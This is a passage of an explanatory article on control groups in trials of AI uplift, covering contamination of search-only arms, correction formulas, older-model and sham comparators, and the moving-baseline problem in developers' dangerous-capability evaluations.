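People in a group with no tool may study without AI or not study at all. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarized by Yang, Urgo and colleagues, nearly 1,000 students practiced math problems with ChatGPT, with a tutoring version of it, or without AI. Students with ChatGPT did better on the practice problems than those without AI, but scored lowest on a later exam without notes. This is much better evidence of harm, because the comparison group did the same practice unaided. The tutoring version had the correct answers and a list of common mistakes, and was told to give only hints. Students who used it did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

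AI access improved later test scores in Contractor and Reyes's trial, where students researched an unfamiliar topic. Students practice math by working through problems, so a chatbot that supplies the answers takes away more of what they need than it does when they are researching a topic.

Reviews that combine many studies tend to favor LLMs. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate LLM use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, 12 studies of LLM learning aids gave an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations over control groups, with very low certainty. The true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, and differences between the control groups may explain some of that range. These reviews do not contradict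 Melumad and Yun, because LLMs could outperform control groups on average and still do worse than search.

Yang, Shin and colleagues compared books, the web and ChatGPT in a study of 92 university students. ChatGPT users understood the key concepts just as well, but books were better for remembering them in the long term. A textbook's author has already selected and organized the material, much as a chatbot does, so the result suggests that this is not the only reason chatbots lead to shallow learning. The amount of reading or the effort of finding the right passage may also matter.

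The choice of text also affects the result. In *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, medical students prepared for a counseling task with ChatGPT, Google, a paper or a video. The ChatGPT and Google groups gave more detailed answers than the paper and video groups, possibly because they could look up whatever the task required.

Comparing a chatbot with a human tutor would test whether the chatbot can replace teaching. A good tutor explains and organizes material but can also hold back an answer until the student has tried, as the tutoring version of ChatGPT did. Tutors also provide encouragement and a fixed time to study, so if students learned more with a tutor, the explanations might have contributed little. A chatbot that teaches much less than a tutor could still help a student who can't afford one.

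## Keeping AI out of the search group

Most of the search groups described so far were supposed to work without AI. Search engines now include AI, so researchers who tell people to use Google are also giving them some AI help. Researchers call it contamination when people in the comparison arm use the tested AI or something like it. Contamination usually makes the tested AI look less useful than it is, because some of its benefit appears in both arms.

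### How AI reaches people who are only searching

AI can reach the search group most directly through the results page. For many queries, Google shows an AI Overview, usually above the links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that about 42% of US participants' ordinary searches triggered one. People don't have to ask for the summary and may read it before they open any website.

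People in a search group can also end up using a chatbot without leaving Google, which has made it easier to move from search results into a chat with its AI (Chow, 2026, *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*). AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search, made up 6.8% of searches in one company's data for October 2026 (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

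The websites themselves increasingly contain AI-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses. Participants probably spend more time on well-connected sites, so AI text likely makes up less than 24% of what they read. It also helps them less than a chatbot would, because a web page can't respond to a participant's own question. Researchers could hardly block all these pages without blocking much of the web.

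AI features in other software are easier to overlook. Word processors, browsers and phones now come with assistants that offer to summarize a page or rewrite a paragraph. Some versions of Google Docs, for example, include Gemini. A participant who would never open a chatbot during a trial might use one of these features without thinking of it as AI.

Finally, people can use their own chatbot outside the session. In a trial that lasts weeks, they can ask ChatGPT at home what went wrong that day and return with the answer. They can also get AI help secondhand from a friend in the AI arm.

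### What practitioners say about cheating

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, of which six concerned biology and seven tested the potential for misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies were not expected to be published, so the interviews cover some experience that readers could not get from papers. However, only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and a small set of interviews can identify problems but not measure how common they are.

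The interviewees described control groups whose resources ranged from basic internet search to human experts or other software. One expected cheating to be "much more salient" than in drug trials, especially when the control group has only the internet, because drug-trial patients probably can't get the drug elsewhere. The problem is worse in long, realistic studies, and in classrooms and workplaces where participants talk to each other.

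*A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that contamination in mental health trials was often modest, though it varied widely and few trials reported it. Contamination may be higher in AI trials, because opening a chatbot is much easier than obtaining a course of therapy.

The interviewees suggested several precautions:

- giving the control group restricted laptops and blocking AI sites on the network
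- keeping the arms apart, for example by scheduling them at different times
- monitoring the control group's AI use
- offering an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to using AI without penalty
- designing incentives so that people have less reason to cheat.

Some also proposed dropping the data of participants who broke the rules. But these participants may differ from the rest, and *Evaluation of biases present in the cohort multiple randomised controlled trial design* explains that excluding people who depart from the protocol generally biases the result. If struggling participants are the most likely to turn to a chatbot, removing them leaves a stronger control group and makes the AI look less helpful.

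Drawing on their own interviews with practitioners, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. They suggest that researchers may need to keep the control group away from certain search engines and websites, and could install monitoring tools on study devices. They also advise researchers to report what they did to prevent contamination, any notable cases of it, and how these may have affected the results. Researchers should look for accidental violations as well as deliberate cheating, because people can break the rules through carelessness or because nobody explained them clearly.

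### Firewalls, filters and logs

The Active Site trial had some of the strictest controls. Hong and colleagues gave participants Chromebooks and smartphones to use during sessions. For the internet-only arm, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every LLM tool the researchers knew of, including AI summaries in search results. The two arms also worked in separate spaces.

The firewalls didn't cover participants' own computers, so the researchers prohibited participants from studying for the tasks at home and asked them in an exit survey about any AI use. Of the 76 people in the internet-only arm, 4 reported using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any of the trial's conclusions. The true number could be higher, since reporting AI use meant admitting to breaking a rule.

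The Scale AI and SecureBio study by Zhang and colleagues relied more on participants' cooperation. The researchers told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which shows links without AI summaries. The study's platform logged every call to its LLMs, so they could check whether anyone had used them during a control task. They could not see whether anyone had opened a chatbot elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

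They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, because most of those doing the written tasks were staff working in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers. This is a good argument against deliberate cheating, but a weaker one against carelessness, since a participant who forgot to select the tab could see an AI summary by accident. Participants who alternated between working with and without LLMs also had to keep changing their habits.

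McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying bonuses to bring participants' motivation closer to a real attacker's, but bonuses also give the control group a reason to use a chatbot. A trial that offers bonuses therefore needs stronger technical controls than one that pays everyone the same.

Another disadvantage of the Web tab is that it removes more than AI. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users can't turn the summaries off, but can select the tab after each search. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, explains how to make the tab the default in Chrome. When she did this, she lost the top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the calculator in the search bar. These losses probably matter little for a difficult biology problem, but they could slow people down in a trial of quick factual questions.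 The search engine would then be a weaker comparator than the one people normally use, which would make the chatbot look better.

### Hiding summaries with a browser extension

A browser extension can remove AI summaries while leaving the rest of the results page alone. Agarwal and Sen built one to study whether AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who mainly used Google and Chrome, and tracked their browsing for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

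When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 links to other websites, compared with 0.61 for those whose summaries were hidden, a reduction of 38%. The summaries also raised the share of searches with no click to another website from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger a summary, which makes it more likely that the summaries caused the difference. Hiding the summaries did not change how often people searched or how satisfied they were with the results.

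Over 95% of people in both groups reported noticing no change or being unsure. This is unusual when comparing AI help with no AI help, and it means disappointment at losing the summaries is unlikely to explain the result. The extension also works automatically, so participants don't have to remember to select a tab.

However, the extension only changes Google results in Chrome on desktop. A trial of chatbots would still have to block the chatbots themselves, along with participants' phones and other browsers. People may also resist changes they can see. Many more participants dropped out of the AI Mode group, and some of them installed other extensions that restored plain web results.

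Agarwal and Sen's experiment shows that AI summaries change how people search. It measured clicks and satisfaction but not how well people completed a task, so it doesn't show how much the summaries would improve a control group's work.

### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

Suppose using a chatbot raises anyone's score by 20 points. Let c be the share of the search group that uses it anyway, and n the share of the AI group that never does. The chatbot raises the search group's average by 20c points and the AI group's by 20(1 − n), so the difference between them is:

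20(1 − n) − 20c = 20(1 − c − n)

If c is 0.25 and n is 0.10, the AI group gains 18 points on average and the search group gains 5. The trial shows a difference of 13 points, even though everyone who uses the chatbot gains 20. In the table, n stays at 0.10 and c varies.

| Share of the search group using the chatbot | Observed difference |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 points |
| 5% | 17 points |
| 25% | 13 points |
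| 50% | 8 points |
| 75% | 3 points |

By this formula, the contamination that participants reported in the Active Site trial would have made little difference. Even if all four people had received the full benefit of an LLM, c would be about 0.05 and the measured effect about 5% too small. Such contamination also can't turn a gain into a loss, so it does not explain why slightly fewer people in the LLM arm completed the core tasks.

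Researchers who know c and n can reverse the calculation, since 13 / 0.65 = 20. A trial of a mobile savings tool for pregnant women, *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, used a similar adjustment as a secondary analysis. Its main analysis compared participants by assigned group, whether or not they used the tool.

The correction assumes, among other things, that the chatbot helps everyone equally. Suppose instead that the 25% who would use it in either arm gain 30 points, while the 65% who use it only when assigned to it gain 20. The AI group's average rises by 7.5 + 13 = 20.5 points and the search group's by 7.5. The difference is still 13 points and the corrected effect is still 20, which is correct for people whose use depends on their assignment but too low for those who would use the chatbot in either arm.

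Another assumption, known as the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects the outcome only through use of the treatment. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* lists it among the standard conditions for this kind of analysis. It may fail in an AI trial because people know which group they are in. If people in the search group are disappointed and make less effort, the correction includes the resulting difference in the chatbot's estimated effect and enlarges it.

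The formula also assumes that both groups use the same AI, that each person either uses it or doesn't, and that nobody's use affects anyone else. The first two assumptions fail with AI summaries, because nearly everyone in a search group may get a little help from a tool that is weaker than the tested chatbot. If a quarter of the search group gained only 8 points from such a tool, the group's average would rise by 2 points and the measured difference between the groups would be 16 points. Dividing 16 by 0.65 gives almost 25 points, which is too high.

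Errors in estimating c matter more when contamination is heavy. With n at 10% and an observed difference of 13 points, raising the estimate of c from 25% to 30% increases the corrected effect from 20 points to about 22. With the same n and an observed difference of 3 points, raising the estimate of c from 75% to 80% increases the corrected effect from 20 points to 30. Preventing contamination is therefore much better than correcting for it afterward.

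Researchers may not want to correct for n. If a company buys a chatbot and 10% of its staff ignore it, the company needs to know the average gain across all staff, which is 18 points.

### The cost of an AI-free web

Even if a trial kept AI out of the search group entirely, that group would not reflect how people now use the web, because AI is part of it. McCaslin and colleagues note that some trials define the control condition as "2023 level online resources". This definition makes the comparator easier to describe, but it compares a new model with what people had several years ago.

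Blocking AI tools doesn't fully recreate the web of 2023 either. Many pages have changed since then, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share containing AI text has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. A search group in late 2026 with every AI tool blocked would therefore see a mix of old pages and new or changed ones. Researchers could limit the group to pages archived before a certain date, but that would also remove recent scientific papers and other useful material.

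An AI-free web still suits a developer that wants a fixed baseline, and any AI use in the search group is then contamination. Measuring what the developer's next model would add today requires a control group with today's tools, so AI use in that group is part of the comparator. In the invented report-writing trial, search scored 60 and search plus the new chatbot scored 75. If AI summaries raised the search score to 64 and the chatbot group still scored 75, the gain from adding the chatbot would fall from 15 points to 11.

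### When people refuse to work without AI

Some people won't join a control group that can't use AI. METR (2026) had this problem while measuring how AI affects experienced open-source developers. Its first study, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025 it began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

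More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of their no-AI tasks. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

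The returning developers finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new developers an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the missing people and tasks were likely the ones AI would have helped most.

Suppose AI saves five hours on each of 40 tasks and one hour on each of 60 others, so the average saving is 2.6 hours. If developers hold back 20 of the tasks where it saves five hours, the average for the remaining 80 is 2 hours. The correction for contamination can't recover the difference, because the missing tasks were never in the trial. Better firewalls wouldn't help either, and might deter more people.

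METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but it would also make recruitment harder, since someone who won't give up AI for half their work is unlikely to accept an even chance of losing it altogether.

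## Earlier and weaker models as the comparison

People who refuse to work without AI may accept an older model. If both arms use the same chat window and receive the same instructions, researchers can also hide from participants which model they have.

A trial that uses an earlier or weaker model as the comparison estimates the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all. In the invented report-writing trial, the first gain was 6 points and the second was 22.

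Identical chat windows don't guarantee that participants stay blinded, because models differ in speed, style and the mistakes they make. Someone who uses both models may learn to tell them apart. This is harder if each participant uses only one, but they can still compare it with the chatbot they use at home. They may notice within a few messages if the control model is very limited.

### A forecasting trial with a restricted assistant

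*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM could help ordinary people make forecasts. In November 2023, 991 participants predicted six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble and the number of commercial flights operating worldwide. The most accurate forecasters had a chance of winning $100.

All participants received a link to what the researchers described as an LLM assistant. The page imitated ChatGPT and looked the same in every arm, but it ran one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model and now several generations old. The third, given to the control group, used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model.

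| Assistant | Model | Instructions | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | GPT-4 Turbo | Use the methods of highly accurate forecasters | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Biased | GPT-4 Turbo | Be overconfident and ignore how often similar events have happened | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Control | DaVinci-003 | Be helpful, but give no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

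Errors on each question are measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so that questions about flights and exchange rates can be averaged together. Errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased assistant.

Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a weak LLM, DaVinci-003, instead of no assistant. They wanted similar engagement in every arm, because people with no assistant might have rushed through the questions, making the GPT-4 Turbo assistants look better than they were. They also thought DaVinci-003 was roughly as capable as free tools like ChatGPT, so it would give the control group little advantage beyond that engagement.

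The researchers excluded participants who never exchanged a message with their assistant. Excluding people after assignment is less of a concern here than it was with cheating, because these participants had not yet seen any difference between the assistants. The researchers could not have applied the same rule to a control group with no assistant.

### Ability and permission to forecast

The control assistant ran on a weaker model than the others and, unlike them, had instructions not to forecast. Ordinary ChatGPT had no such instructions, so the control was less useful for forecasting than the free tools the researchers had in mind.

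Separating the two differences would take four arms:

| | Told to give no forecasts | Allowed to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci-003 | The control group | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not tested | The superforecasting and biased groups |

The trial compared opposite corners of this table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 Turbo without forecasts would have given an average error of 0.85. Then 0.04 of the superforecasting assistant's 0.21 advantage would come from the better model and 0.17 from permission to forecast. If the error would have been 0.72, the split would be almost the reverse, and the published results are compatible with both.

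The restriction also weakens the blinding. A participant who asks for a prediction and gets a refusal learns that the model won't help with the main task, even without knowing which model it is. Requiring one message may have ensured that people opened the assistant, but not that they worked equally hard afterward.

### Why the biased assistant also beat the control

Schoenegger and colleagues designed the biased assistant to give poor advice. When they asked it the six questions directly, its forecasts were 471% too high for migrants arriving in Europe by sea and 322% too high for AI papers published. The superforecasting assistant was off by 20% and 55% on the same two questions. It was closer than the biased assistant on all six, yet people who used the biased assistant did slightly better overall than those who used the superforecasting one.

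The 24% to 28% reduction in error therefore can't be credited mainly to the quality of the forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think more carefully. Alternatively, any rough number may help someone who has no idea what a plausible answer looks like. Participants with the biased assistant had lower average errors than the control group on five of the six questions, including the one about AI papers.

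One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, had a large influence on the result. Hash rate measures the network's total computing power, and many people appear to have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The median answer in the biased group was about five orders of magnitude higher than in the superforecasting group, and happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers dropped the question after seeing the data, so these figures need replication.

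The most informative comparison in the trial may be between the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants. Both were allowed to forecast, and they differed only in their instructions. In the planned analysis, the difference between them was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant was better by 0.08, which was significant. In both analyses, the gap between good and bad instructions was much smaller than the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the control.

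The ranking changes when each group's forecasts are combined by taking the median on each question. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant. Taking the median usually cancels out individual mistakes but not a mistake that everyone shares, so the biased assistant may have stopped individuals from guessing wildly while pushing the whole group in the same wrong direction. This result is also fragile, because the biased assistant had the best group forecasts when the Bitcoin question was included.

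The trial had no arm without an LLM. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that all three assistants could have made people perform worse than they would have alone, although they consider this unlikely. A control group with no assistant would have shown whether this happened, but the trial would have lost the equal engagement they wanted.

### A blinded comparison among neurosurgeons

*Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models* (Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained CNS-Obsidian, a model specialized in neurosurgery, on articles from three journals and tested it against GPT-4o at a New York hospital for three months in 2024. After seeing a patient, a doctor uploaded one image and a one-line summary. The software randomly chose a model for each conversation without telling the doctor which, and the doctor rated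 the model's list of possible diagnoses as helpful or unhelpful.

The researchers wanted to show that their much smaller model was not meaningfully worse than GPT-4o, the established tool. This is called a non-inferiority trial.

| Outcome | CNS-Obsidian (32 conversations) | GPT-4o (38 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rated the list helpful | 41% | 58% |
| List included the correct diagnosis | 59% | 66% |
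| Share of listed diagnoses that were correct | 17% | 11% |

With only 70 conversations, the trial could not rule out that CNS-Obsidian was much worse than GPT-4o. Approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published counts, run from 40 percentage points worse than GPT-4o to 6 points better for helpfulness, and from 29 points worse to 16 better for accuracy. Alyakin and colleagues conclude that CNS-Obsidian was non-inferior because neither of these differences was statistically significant. To show non-inferiority, however, researchers need to decide how much worse the new tool may be and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse than that.

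GPT-4o also graded accuracy by extracting the diagnoses from each answer and deciding whether the correct one was among them. The task was fairly simple, but another model would have been a more neutral grader. GPT-4o's longer lists gave it more chances to include the correct diagnosis, which is why the third row of the table favors CNS-Obsidian.

Those longer and more conversational answers could also have undermined the blinding. Because the software chose a model for each conversation, a doctor who used it several times could have seen both styles. Randomizing by conversation makes good use of a small number of doctors, but it gives them more opportunity to recognize the models than assigning each doctor to one model would.

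Blinding in this trial protected the ratings of the models' answers from bias. The doctors consulted the models only after seeing the patient, and the researchers didn't measure whether the doctors' own diagnoses improved. The doctors used the tool for only 70 of 959 consultations, so neither model could have made much difference to the department's work.

### Flowcharts and two GPT models on a help desk

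In *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2023), Peng, Swiatek and colleagues tested three versions of a bot that Microsoft's software developers used for login and system access problems. In the existing version, users clicked through categories until they reached a relevant document. The two new versions, one using GPT-4 and the other GPT-3.5, let users ask questions in their own words and answered from the same documents.

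The researchers counted how often people gave up on the bot and asked an engineer for help. Among users who engaged with a bot, 17.1% of those with the flowchart asked for an engineer, compared with 7.9% of those with the GPT bots. In the second half of the experiment, when both GPT models were available, the rates were 8.4% with GPT-3.5 and 10% with GPT-4, a difference that chance could easily produce.

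The approximate 95% interval for the effect of using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 runs from a 4-percentage-point decrease in requests for an engineer to a 7-point increase. Replacing the flowchart with a GPT bot reduced requests by 9.2 points, so that change probably mattered much more than upgrading the model. GPT-3.5 may already have been good enough to find the right document, and some users may have needed an engineer whatever the bot told them.

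Peng and colleagues' result would have looked like a failure for AI support if they had tested GPT-4 only against GPT-3.5. Testing it only against the flowchart might have led Microsoft to pay for GPT-4 unnecessarily. Peng and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 cost 7.5 cents per question and GPT-3.5 cost 0.3 cents.

Users could easily tell a flowchart from a chat, but probably not one GPT model from the other, so the comparison with the flowchart may partly reflect curiosity about a new kind of bot. The experiment randomized sessions rather than users, so someone who got a poor answer from one bot could return with the same question and get a different bot. For the final month, Peng and colleagues checked whether this mattered by looking only at each person's first session. Users requested an engineer in 20.4% of these sessions with the flowchart and 6.3% with the GPT bots, so repeat visits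 don't explain the main result.

### Randomizing workers across thirteen models

A trial can compare several models instead of choosing one older model. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either no AI or one of 13 LLMs of different sizes. The design resembles a drug trial that compares different doses, which the FDA guideline lists as a type of control. Here the dose was training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model.

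Each translator completed five short translations from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, after an initial one without AI. Translations took 10 minutes on average without AI and just under 7 minutes with it. Among translations done with AI, using a model with ten times the training compute reduced the time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. An analysis using the logarithm of time implies a reduction of about 9%, so the size of the time saving depends somewhat on the method.

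Only 108 of the 1,500 translations in the analysis came from people without AI, which corresponds to about 22 translators. Merali used most of the sample to compare models with each other. This suits a study of how productivity changes as models improve, but it makes the estimate of the gain over having no AI less precise.

Translators who were slower on the initial task gained more from better models. Merali reports that ten times the compute saved them 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for faster translators. Both percentages appear to be based on the same average time, so the slower group's saving would be smaller as a share of its own, longer time, though still larger than the faster group's. Schoenegger and colleagues found no such difference between more and less skilled forecasters, so the difference may depend on the task.

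A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Workers finished about 8% faster for each year of model progress. For the time analysis, Merali gave the group without AI a release date of zero months. If the 8% estimate included that group, it reflects some of the gain from having any AI, and the gain from a newer model alone could be smaller.

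The quality of the work followed a different pattern. Merali graded the models' own answers to the analytical tasks as well as the workers' answers:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Workers without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Workers with AI, regardless of the model | About 4.35 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0 to more than 6.0 |

Workers improved the answers of weak models and made those of strong models worse. As a result, work quality did not differ detectably between workers with the best models and those with the worst, though both groups did better than workers without AI. Merali suggests that people stop once their work is good enough, but they may also have failed to recognize answers better than their own. Each model had only a few dozen users, so the estimate can't rule out a small gain from better models.

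A trial that compared only a strong model with a weak one could therefore find no improvement in quality even if the strong model was far better on its own. If workers later learned to stop changing its answers, quality could rise quickly without any change to the model. The translators' grades did improve with better models, so people don't always cancel out a better model's advantage.

Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, and their developers may have trained them differently. Random assignment makes the workers comparable but not the 13 models, so adding more workers would not fully separate the effect of compute on productivity from these other differences. In the later trial, the estimated 6% reduction in time for ten times the compute was not statistically significant.

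### Anthropic's trials across model generations

AI developers compare a new model with others when they assess its risk. They often publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

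| Group | People | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | 3 | Above 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |

The internet-only row gives a bound because Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. The table is also based on the assumption that the internet-only group had the same three days as the two Claude groups. Mythos Preview users also did better on average than Opus 4.6 users, but Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment in its account of the trial, so the groups may have differed in skill. With only six people in the internet-only control group, six extra failures by one person would raise the group's average by one.

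The worse figure for Opus 4.6 in the last column can't show that it was a step backward from the older Opus 4.5, because the two trials differed. The Opus 4.5 trial had different participants, who could spread the same 16 hours of work over four days instead of three, and its own internet-only group of 11 people. A fairer comparison would start with each model's gain over its own control group. If the controls had averaged 7.5 failures in the Opus 4.5 trial and 9 in the later one (invented numbers), the gains would be 1.9 and 2.4 fewer failures, and Opus 4.6 would look better. Even this comparison would assume that the extra day helped people with and without AI equally.

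Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a human participant. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using the model. As in Merali's later trial, the people seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, although five runs are too few to be sure.

### Comparators for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

The next cards relied less on older models as a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial that compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but that group was very small. In a biology trial, five teams of three all had the model, and the card describes no comparison group.

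Another exercise compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had Mythos 5. Six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using LLMs and worked on protecting a crop from disease. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

This design can't measure what the model adds, because nobody worked without it. It also depends on the assumption that specialists would have won if nobody had AI. That is plausible, but six teams provide little evidence either way. If all teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

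Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders could not reliably tell specialist and generalist submissions apart. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no control group to test that belief.

Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model as equal to the old one or lower. Experts may notice weaknesses that a scoring scheme would miss, but their ratings can change between rounds of testing because they chose a different scenario or became harder to impress. Giving the same experts both models in random order, through the same chat window, would reduce these problems and allow blinding.

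*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the company's higher risk threshold. But it criticizes Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemistry, and for disclosing no independent check of these risks.

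### The moving-baseline problem

The moving-baseline problem, the "boiling frog" problem mentioned earlier, arises when a developer compares each model only with the one before it. If the developer investigates only gains of 10 points or more on a dangerous task, five successive upgrades of 5 points each would add 25 points without triggering an investigation.

| Upgrade | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original model |
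|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |

No single test triggers the 10-point alarm, even though the fifth model is 25 points better than the original. If every new model were compared with the original, the second upgrade would trigger it.

Random error makes the problem worse. If each trial has a standard error of 3 points, a 5-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11. The developer could run five trials, find no significant difference in most of them, and describe each model as similar to its predecessor.

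Adding up the five estimates would show the trend only imprecisely, because errors from independent trials accumulate. The total would have a standard error of 3 × √5, or about 6.7 points, and an interval from 12 to 38. One trial of the fifth model against the original, with the same standard error of 3, would give an interval from 19 to 31. All five trials would also have to match, and the differences between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 trials show that this is hard to arrange even within one company.

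Anthropic's Mythos Preview card uses both fixed and moving comparisons. It defines uplift in biology and chemistry relative to the tools available in 2023, a baseline that doesn't rise with each release. For the protocol-writing trial, it also sets an absolute standard of fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average among people with access to the model. This standard doesn't change as older models improve, but it doesn't show how much of the performance comes from the model. A developer worried about what people can now do may not need to know that before taking precautions.

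In a separate trial, ten biologists each planned a hypothetical catastrophe with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if at least one plan was credible, owed a lot to the model, and was distinguishable from the results of earlier model generations. Graders found the results consistent with those of earlier models. If "earlier" means the last model or two, each model in a series of small improvements could be judged consistent with earlier ones. The plans also had technical gaps, so the comparison with earlier models did not decide the outcome here.

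Skipping trials creates a similar risk. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may omit expensive tests, including uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier. This is reasonable for one minor release, but several minor releases can add up to a major one. Anthropic could catch this in its periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together, if it compares the newest model with a baseline from several releases earlier.

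Users' limits can also hide a buildup in model capability. If users limit what strong models achieve, as the workers in Merali's later trial did, tests of people using the models may show no gain from one release to the next, even while the models alone keep improving. A developer that also tests each model without a human would notice the widening gap and could then check whether better-trained users can close it.

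A developer can keep an old model as a fixed comparator more easily than it can recreate the web of 2023, because it can store the model and run it again. It would not need a full trial for every release, but could add a group with the old model whenever the estimated gains since the last such comparison reached, say, half the alarm level. Outside researchers have less control, since they can lose access to their comparator when a company retires it.

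## Sham AI that gives no real help

A sham AI lets researchers measure how much people gain just from believing that they have AI. Comparing a new model with an older one can't show this, because the older model still helps people. In a sham comparison, researchers tell one group that an AI system is supporting it and another group that it has no support, then give both groups the same task with no AI. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups must come from what they believe. In the invented report-writing trial, this difference was the 4-point gap between sham AI and nothing.

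Researchers can also, though more rarely, compare a working system with a sham, so that the measured benefit excludes the effect of believing that the system helps. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that had done this.

### Word puzzles with an imaginary assistant

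Kosch and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people rearranged scrambled letters to spell English words, with 45 seconds for each puzzle. They told some participants that an AI would watch them through their webcam, estimate their stress from their pulse and facial expressions, and choose puzzles of a suitable difficulty. The webcam came on, and an animation appeared to show the picture being analyzed. Everyone actually got the puzzles in random order.

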